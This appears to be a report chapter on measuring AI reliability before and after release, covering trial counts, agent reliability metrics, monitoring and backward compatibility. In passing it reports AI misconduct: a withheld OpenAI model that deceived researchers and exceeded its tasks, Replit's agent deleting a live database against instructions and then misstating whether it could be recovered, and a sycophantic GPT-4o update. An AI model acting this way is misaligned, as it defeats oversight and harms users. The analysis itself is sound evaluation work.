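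An agent fitted to people in general may work less well with a particular person. One of Hamade and colleagues' engines, which used a general version of Maia to predict its partner's next moves, scored 66.5% in the coin-toss format when paired with the Maia it had been built for. When it was paired with models of 23 individual players, its median score was 53.3%, though it still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of them. Engines built for Maia lost when their partner was a weak conventional engine with a different style. Some of the engines' advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which would not help a human partner.

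The chess experiments used only simulated partners, and the driving experiments used recorded or simulated traffic. Recorded drivers follow their original path even if it leads into the agent's car, so some collisions were unavoidable. Real drivers might brake or learn to anticipate an unusual car, as people in the Overcooked study learned to anticipate self-play agents, which could make the anchor less useful. They might also react in ways the recordings do not contain. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore leave open how well their results would apply to real roads.

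## Testing reliability before release

Tests in simulated traffic can show that one driving agent is better than another, but a company has to show that a system fails rarely enough before releasing it. That takes more trials than most tests include. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

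n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a result. A tester needs about 300 clean trials to show that a system fails less than once in 100, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

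Such tests are expensive for agents but feasible. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* lists a cost of $666 to run Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, once through the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. That is about $4 per task, so 3,000 trials would cost about $12,000. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would cost $1.2 million.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure and a description of the operating conditions. They would count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the final answer is right. They would count it as a success if a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a person for help.

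Reliability test results apply only to the exact configuration tested. After a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, developers have to retest whatever the change could affect, so fixing a failure also requires new trials. Restarting the count after each fix is risky if the fixes don't work, because the system gets another chance to pass by luck. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-trial test without a failure, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

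Random trials can also miss rare but severe failures. Suppose an agent always fails under a condition that occurs in one request out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 random requests has a 74% chance of missing that condition. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause failures, such as corrupted inputs or broken tools. If the agent passes 300 trials under the rare condition, its failure rate there is below about 1%. The condition then adds less than one failure per million requests, if the developer has estimated its frequency correctly.

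### Repeating and altering the same tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used far fewer tasks, but ran each one many times under different conditions to see how agents fail. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically answer more than 90% correctly. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state.

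The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks describes these errors, which include wrong passenger details and answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy.

For each model, the protocol had six parts:

- The researchers ran every task five times with the same instructions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.
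- They had the language model GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- They injected faults into calls to tools with probability 0.2, mostly timeouts, server errors and limits on the number of requests.
- They altered the format of data and tools, for instance by changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
- After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.
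- They had GPT-4o read the record of each run, look for broken rules and grade their severity.

This is at least 12 passes through each benchmark, which would cost about $8,000 for GAIA at Claude Opus 4's price.

The protocol may test faults less severely than it seems to, and paraphrasing more severely. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the injected faults remain after these retries, so about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information when paraphrasing, but the filter described in the paper removes only very short paraphrases, so some failures may come from paraphrases that changed the task.

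### The twelve measures

From these runs, Rabanser and colleagues calculate twelve scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Choice of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
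| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Formats | The same ratio with altered formats |
| | Wording | The same ratio with paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUC |
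| | Brier measure | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of violations, among tasks that have any |

An agent that completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% when they are paraphrased has a wording score of 0.75. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, the researchers compare only successful runs for the two measures of actions, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

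The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, and the robustness score is the average of its three measures. The predictability score is the Brier measure alone, because that measure already reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The safety score is calculated separately, as

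1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. If a task has several violations, only the most severe one counts. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks still has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth group in the average, these violations would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, so the researchers leave safety out of the average.

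### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same nine tasks and always fails the tenth. The second has a 90% chance of solving each task on each run.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 1 | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| Tasks solved in all five of five runs | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
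| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 90% | 99.999% |

Users can learn to work around the first agent's failures but not the second's, as with the two versions of the readmission model. If a tester counted only the best of five attempts, the second agent would look better than the first.

The formula for outcome consistency corrects the one in the first version of the paper, which used an estimate of variance that was too large for pass-or-fail results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the old estimate reduced the score to zero for every task on which the five runs did not all agree. The second agent would have scored about 0.59 under the old formula.

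Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. A few runs often agree by chance, so the second agent would score 0.76 on average with three runs, 0.71 with five and 0.64 with many. Testers should therefore compare only agents run the same number of times.

The share of tasks solved in every run is easier to interpret because it combines ability with consistency. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports this figure for 18 models on routine business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52% of tasks in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36%, and three models solved almost none. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models need more work.

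### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved slightly overall across 24 months of releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models. Agents chose similar actions from run to run, but the order varied. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can find more ways to solve a task.

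Paraphrasing caused agents more trouble than technical faults did. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, while scores for robustness to paraphrasing range from 0.66 to 1. The injected faults were mild, which may explain part of this difference. Most leading models handled paraphrased airline requests well, probably because those tasks allow few valid sequences of actions. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may begin a different search and move further from the answer with each step.

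Two of the dashboard's pages, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a closer comparison of two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
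| Brier measure | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Wording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task instead of the five in the published protocol. On that basis, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in four runs and GPT-5.5 in five. These differences are too small to show that either model is more consistent or safer.

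Much of the improvement in the Brier measure comes from higher accuracy. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and always reports 79.5% confidence would score 0.837, almost the same as GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.2 would have scored 0.761 if it had always reported its average success rate, well above its actual 0.695. GPT-5.5 has therefore largely stopped overstating its confidence, but its ratings add little information about which tasks it got wrong.

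Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that nearly always fails will have consistent outcomes. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) have the same outcome consistency, 0.84.

The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on where the scores start. Across both benchmarks, the dashboard's agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Reliability has less room to improve because even the lowest score is fairly high. The best agent closes 58% of the gap between the lowest reliability score and a perfect one, compared with 76% for accuracy. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

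Faults in the tests may have distorted earlier results. When the researchers checked the software that ran GAIA, they found that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. Another fault made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing the final results. Removing the 24 faulty airline tasks also improved the predictability scores, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

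In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. Its results therefore do not cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models, the first of which came out that September.

### Objections to the measures

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that more capable models will make separate reliability tests redundant. This would require perfect accuracy, which they think models are unlikely to reach because developers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

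Variation can be useful too, and not only in brainstorming. An agent that tries different routes may get around an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed plan. The researchers reply that users can change the weights of the measures or leave out the one for consistency of actions. For example, a bank that has to audit an agent's work might keep that measure, while a research team might drop it.

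This flexibility makes the overall score harder to use. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objected that an earlier version of the paper weighted the groups equally by default but gave little guidance on choosing other weights. The reviewer also asked whether some measures overlap, which would count the same strength twice.

Developers could also raise the scores without making an agent more useful. In an extreme case, an agent that fails every task and always reports zero confidence would have perfect outcome consistency and a perfect Brier measure. Less obvious forms of gaming are more likely, such as training an agent on the kinds of paraphrase used in the test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws on Corso and colleagues' study of image classifiers to warn that improving a system's test scores may not improve its performance in real use.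 Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of gaming and say that good scores should be necessary for release but not sufficient.

They also concede that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of agents' work. They used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results. The PREreview reviewer notes that developers often improve reliability through the scaffold, for example by adding retries or human checks. Running models at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

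The confidence and safety scores depend on language models' own judgements. Ordinary users of commercial models cannot see a model's internal activity, but they can gauge its confidence by comparing repeated answers, though this costs more. The researchers therefore go too far in defending self-rated confidence as the only method open to these users. The safety scores are less certain, because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the conduct of much newer models. The researchers list human checks of these judgements as future work.

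### Deciding whether to release

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot to real work. They do not propose specific minimums, which would depend on how much harm a failure could do and whether a person reviews the agent's actions.

Setting a minimum for each reliability measure is safer than setting one for the average. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has an overall reliability of 0.85, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than chance. The discrimination score would be far more useful than the overall score to a company that planned to let this agent act alone whenever it was confident.

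The test also has to be large enough to show that the agent meets the threshold. Suppose an airline will accept a serious violation in fewer than one conversation out of 1,000. An agent with no violations in 78 runs, three for each of 26 tasks, could still have a true rate of nearly 4%, even if the runs were independent. They are not fully independent, because an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. If all three runs of each task always had the same result, the test would amount to only 26 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 11%. The airline would need about 3,000 conversations without a serious violation, covering the variety of requests its customers make.

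Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given warning of several well-known failures. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which a compliance test might have caught. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and repeated runs might have shown that its answers varied. The argument relies on hindsight, because the researchers' experiments did not include those systems.

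An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated, with good scores on all twelve measures, and still pursue a goal its user does not share. Developers look for this with alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, including when it could gain by deceiving them.

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how it behaved in testing. Reuters reported that month that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. According to Gangwar, people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. The faults found in testing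 matter most when an agent works without human help.

OpenAI shelved its newest model and confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a more capable model because of how it behaves. OpenAI's phrase gives no threshold or score, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far the model fell short or whether a competitor's model would have passed.

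## Measuring reliability and human use after release

Tests before release cover only some of the conditions a system will meet, so an organisation has to keep measuring once people use it. The organisation can first run the system without showing anyone the output, then release it to a few users and compare it with current practice in a randomised trial. After that, it monitors the system continuously and investigates serious failures.

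### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases alongside current practice, but nobody sees its output. A hospital could run the readmission model on every patient it discharges for three months, then check which of them were readmitted. This can expose faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the record hours after the prediction is due. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive. Because nobody acts on the predictions, they cannot change the outcomes.

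A silent trial cannot show how people will respond. Doctors might ignore the alerts or follow them too readily. Agents are also hard to test this way. Software can record and block the first action an agent tries to take, but the agent's later steps depend on the result of that action, so they go untested.

In a staged release, a small share of users get the system first, and the developer expands access if no serious problem appears. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000. Releasing it to 1% of users would produce about one such answer a day instead of 100. The small scale also makes the fault harder to find, because on any given day there is a 37% chance that it does not occur, and staff may miss it when it does. Slow changes, such as users gradually ceasing to check the answers, will not show up in a short stage. Volunteers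 may be more skilled or more forgiving than other users, so developers can better predict how the full release will go if they choose early users at random.

### Randomised comparison and the GPT-4o update

A randomised comparison assigns users or cases by chance to the new system or to current practice. Like the Swedish mammography trial, it measures the combined effect of the system and people's response to it. Detecting small effects requires many cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 20% to 18%, a hospital would need about 6,000 patients in each group. A doctor who sees predictions for half her patients may start treating the other half differently. The hospital can avoid this by randomising doctors instead of patients, but it then needs a larger trial.

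Random assignment does not help if the trial measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard test results looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

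The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User approval was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used it in training, through an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a test based on approval will favour the same fault as the training did. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

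### Monitoring and incident review

Continuous monitoring tracks a system's inputs, its outputs and, where possible, the actual outcomes. Changes in the inputs show up at once, for example when the hospital starts admitting older patients. But these changes don't always affect accuracy, which can also fall while the inputs look the same. If a new clinic nearby keeps patients out of hospital, the readmission model will overstate their risk even though their records look no different.

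Outcomes are more informative but noisy. Suppose the hospital learns the outcomes of 200 predictions a week and the model is normally wrong on 5% of them. Chance alone will often move the weekly error rate by up to 3 percentage points either way. If the hospital raises an alarm above 8% and the true error rate rises to 8%, the alarm will sound in only about half the weeks. Tracking groups of patients separately leaves fewer outcomes for each group.

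Monitoring counts the kinds of failure that someone has thought to count, while incident review examines a single failure to find out why the safeguards did not stop it. For example, in July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

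A review of the incident finds three faults with different remedies, though a monitoring system might log them as one failed task. The agent disobeyed an instruction, and better training might make that rarer. It also had permission to change live data, and removing that permission limits the harm if it disobeys again. It then gave false information about recovery, so users need a way to restore data that does not depend on what the agent says.

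An incident review happens only if someone reports the incident, and it cannot show how often similar failures occur. Reviewers also know the outcome, which can make a failure look more predictable than it was. Turning each incident into a test for later versions avoids relying on the reviewers' judgement alone.

### Why live accuracy is hard to know

Outcomes often take time to appear, so organisations use quicker substitutes. The hospital must wait weeks to see who returns, and the mammography trial needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. For colonoscopy, a standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Identifying an adenoma takes laboratory work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports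 that Norway's national registry instead tracks the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such a substitute is useful only as long as it rises and falls with the measure it replaces.

A model's decisions can prevent some outcomes from being observed. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan, so it can't see when its model rejects someone who would have repaid. The bank can find some of these errors by approving a small random share of the applications that the model would reject.

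OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has a similar gap in its measurements of the company's own coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose a classifier can judge 80 of 100 tasks and counts 48 successes. The reported success rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. The definition of success also matters, because agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

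OpenAI updated its method for a second report in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | no earlier figure | 79% (August to mid-October) |
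| Writing code that runs and serves models | no earlier figure | 25% (August to mid-October) |

The agents probably improved, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. For example, if monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of a team's tasks and writing serving code made up the rest, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents. The success rates for each kind of task are therefore more useful than the average, and they also help researchers decide what to delegate.

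Reliability is hardest to measure when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose the readmission model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of returning, and the hospital places them all in its outpatient programme, which halves the risk. About 20 return, so the model's estimate looks twice as high as it should be. If the developer retrains the model on these outcomes, it will give similar patients a lower risk, and the hospital may stop offering them the programme. Predictions from a silent trial avoid this distortion. After release, the hospital can withhold predictions from the doctors of a randomly chosen group of patients, if that is ethical, and compare this group's outcomes with those of the other patients.

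### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows how badly a widely used model can perform before anyone outside the company checks it. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

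The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The result was worse on the measure closest to team performance, since only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly with antibiotics by clinicians.

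Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, re-examined the original version using 77,582 stays at Michigan. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to test or treat for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. A blood test or an antibiotic order shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that uses such orders as inputs may only be reflecting that suspicion. Counting these late predictions can therefore overstate how well the model detects sepsis independently of the doctor. The study does not show how well the revised model works.

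### Override rates and attention

Outcome data alone cannot show whether people are still checking a system's work. The override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject, is easy to record but ambiguous. If the doctor with the readmission model never overrides a correct prediction, the doctor may be checking each prediction or accepting all of them without checking.

| | Model's error rate | Share of errors the doctor catches | Override rate | Errors that take effect |
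|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Later, with a better model | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Later, with a less attentive doctor | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |

The override rate halves in both later cases, but the number of errors that reach patients halves in one and triples in the other.

An audit can help show whether the model has improved or the first doctor has stopped paying attention. The hospital draws a random sample of the predictions that the doctor accepted and asks a second doctor to assess those patients without seeing the model's answer or the first doctor's decision. Out of 300 accepted predictions, the second doctor should find about 3 errors in the first case and about 19 in the second. This takes expert time, and the second doctor can be wrong too. If the patients' outcomes later become known, they can settle some of the disagreements between the doctors.

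Planted test cases measure attention more directly. The organisation inserts a few cases with advice it knows is wrong and counts how many the user catches. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. With 50 planted cases, the attentive doctor would catch about 40 and the inattentive one about 20. The cases have to look like the model's real errors, because obvious mistakes make users seem more careful than they are. Software also has to withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it.

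The time users spend checking outputs is easier to measure. A user who approves a ten-page report in five seconds has not read it, but a long pause may reflect either careful thought or an interruption. Checking time is most useful for comparing cases. If the doctor spends no more time on patients when the model is unsure, she is probably not using its confidence estimates.

Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but only when users notice them and mind them. The Air Canada customer discovered the chatbot's mistake when the airline refused his refund. A user flattered by a sycophantic model may never complain.

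### Reverted work

In software, an organisation can also count how often developers undo a change after accepting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of proposed code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of changes that reverted earlier work did not rise.

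The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' own use of it. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

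The steady revert rate suggests there was no sudden, obvious damage. It may not reflect less obvious faults, because people have to notice a fault before they can revert it, and people at this company were checking less.

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

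The number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, by the researchers' estimate, but total output rose faster. The researchers warn that revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of human review as well as for output.

Public software projects show some of the same pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members of the project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 AI organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes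 was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

### Skills when the system is absent

All these measures concern work done with the system, so they cannot show whether people could still do the work without it. That matters if the hospital expects them to take over when the system fails. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on this question. In that study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps.

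The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months after. This was a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

The endoscopists may have come to rely on the AI to draw their attention to polyps. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning endoscopists at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. The drop is still enough reason for a hospital to schedule some examinations without AI and track the results, especially since figures for AI-assisted examinations could stay high while unaided skill declined.

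### Driverless cars and human drivers

The reliability of driverless cars is easier to measure than that of most systems. Injury crashes become known quickly, the operator must report them, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

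| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, before allowing for errors in the human benchmark.

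Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an older essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, puts the American rate at around one death per 100 million miles. Even a record of no deaths in 271.3 million miles would show with 95% confidence only that Waymo's rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human average.

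The benchmark also has weaknesses. Police records miss many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and excludes freeways. As Quartz (2026) notes, the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the figures do not show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

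Here too, the average hides differences between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses public crash reports and lists the ones it counted, so outside researchers can repeat the work.

### Legal duties in the European Union

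The EU's AI Act will make some of this measurement compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and that its design helps them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

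As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main deadline. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A product on the market before its deadline does not have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly.

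Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the rules on accuracy and oversight and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, but they concern high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

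Some other duties already apply. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Neither rule requires a company to measure how often its chatbot misleads people. Even for high-risk systems, the Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and Cooley says their late arrival is the main reason the rules for stand-alone systems were delayed.

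## Updating a model without breaking what users rely on

A developer who finds faults in a deployed model usually replaces it with a version that scores higher on average. But users still decide when to trust the new version based on their experience with the old one. If the new version fails where the old one did not, users can make worse decisions with the better model until they learn where it fails.

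### How a better model can make decisions worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who uses a model that predicts readmissions. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old model is correct for 95% of all patients and for every elderly patient, so she stops checking its predictions for the elderly. The new model is correct for 98% of all patients, but all 20 of its errors concern elderly patients. The error rate on the predictions she doesn't check rises from 0 to 10%.

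The table assumes that she catches 80% of the model's errors among the patients she does check.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 200 elderly patients (unchecked) | 0 | 20 |
| Errors among 800 other patients (checked) | 50 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Errors left after the doctor's checks | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 99% | 98% |

The new model makes 30 fewer errors, but twice as many go uncaught. The doctor also spends her time checking 800 predictions that are all correct. If she knew the new pattern of errors, she could check only the elderly patients, and 4 errors would remain. The harm therefore comes from applying old habits to a new model, which may continue for a long time because she no longer checks the predictions that have become unreliable.

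### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

The old readmission model was right about 950 patients. The new one is right about 930 of them, so the score is 930/950, or 97.9%. The other 20 are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is usually their share of all cases, here 20/1,000 = 2%. The two measures are linked by

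negative flip rate = (old accuracy) × (1 − C).

The new model also corrects 50 of the old one's errors. Subtracting the 20 negative flips leaves a net gain of 30 cases, or 3 percentage points. Comparing the two models' accuracy would show only this net gain.

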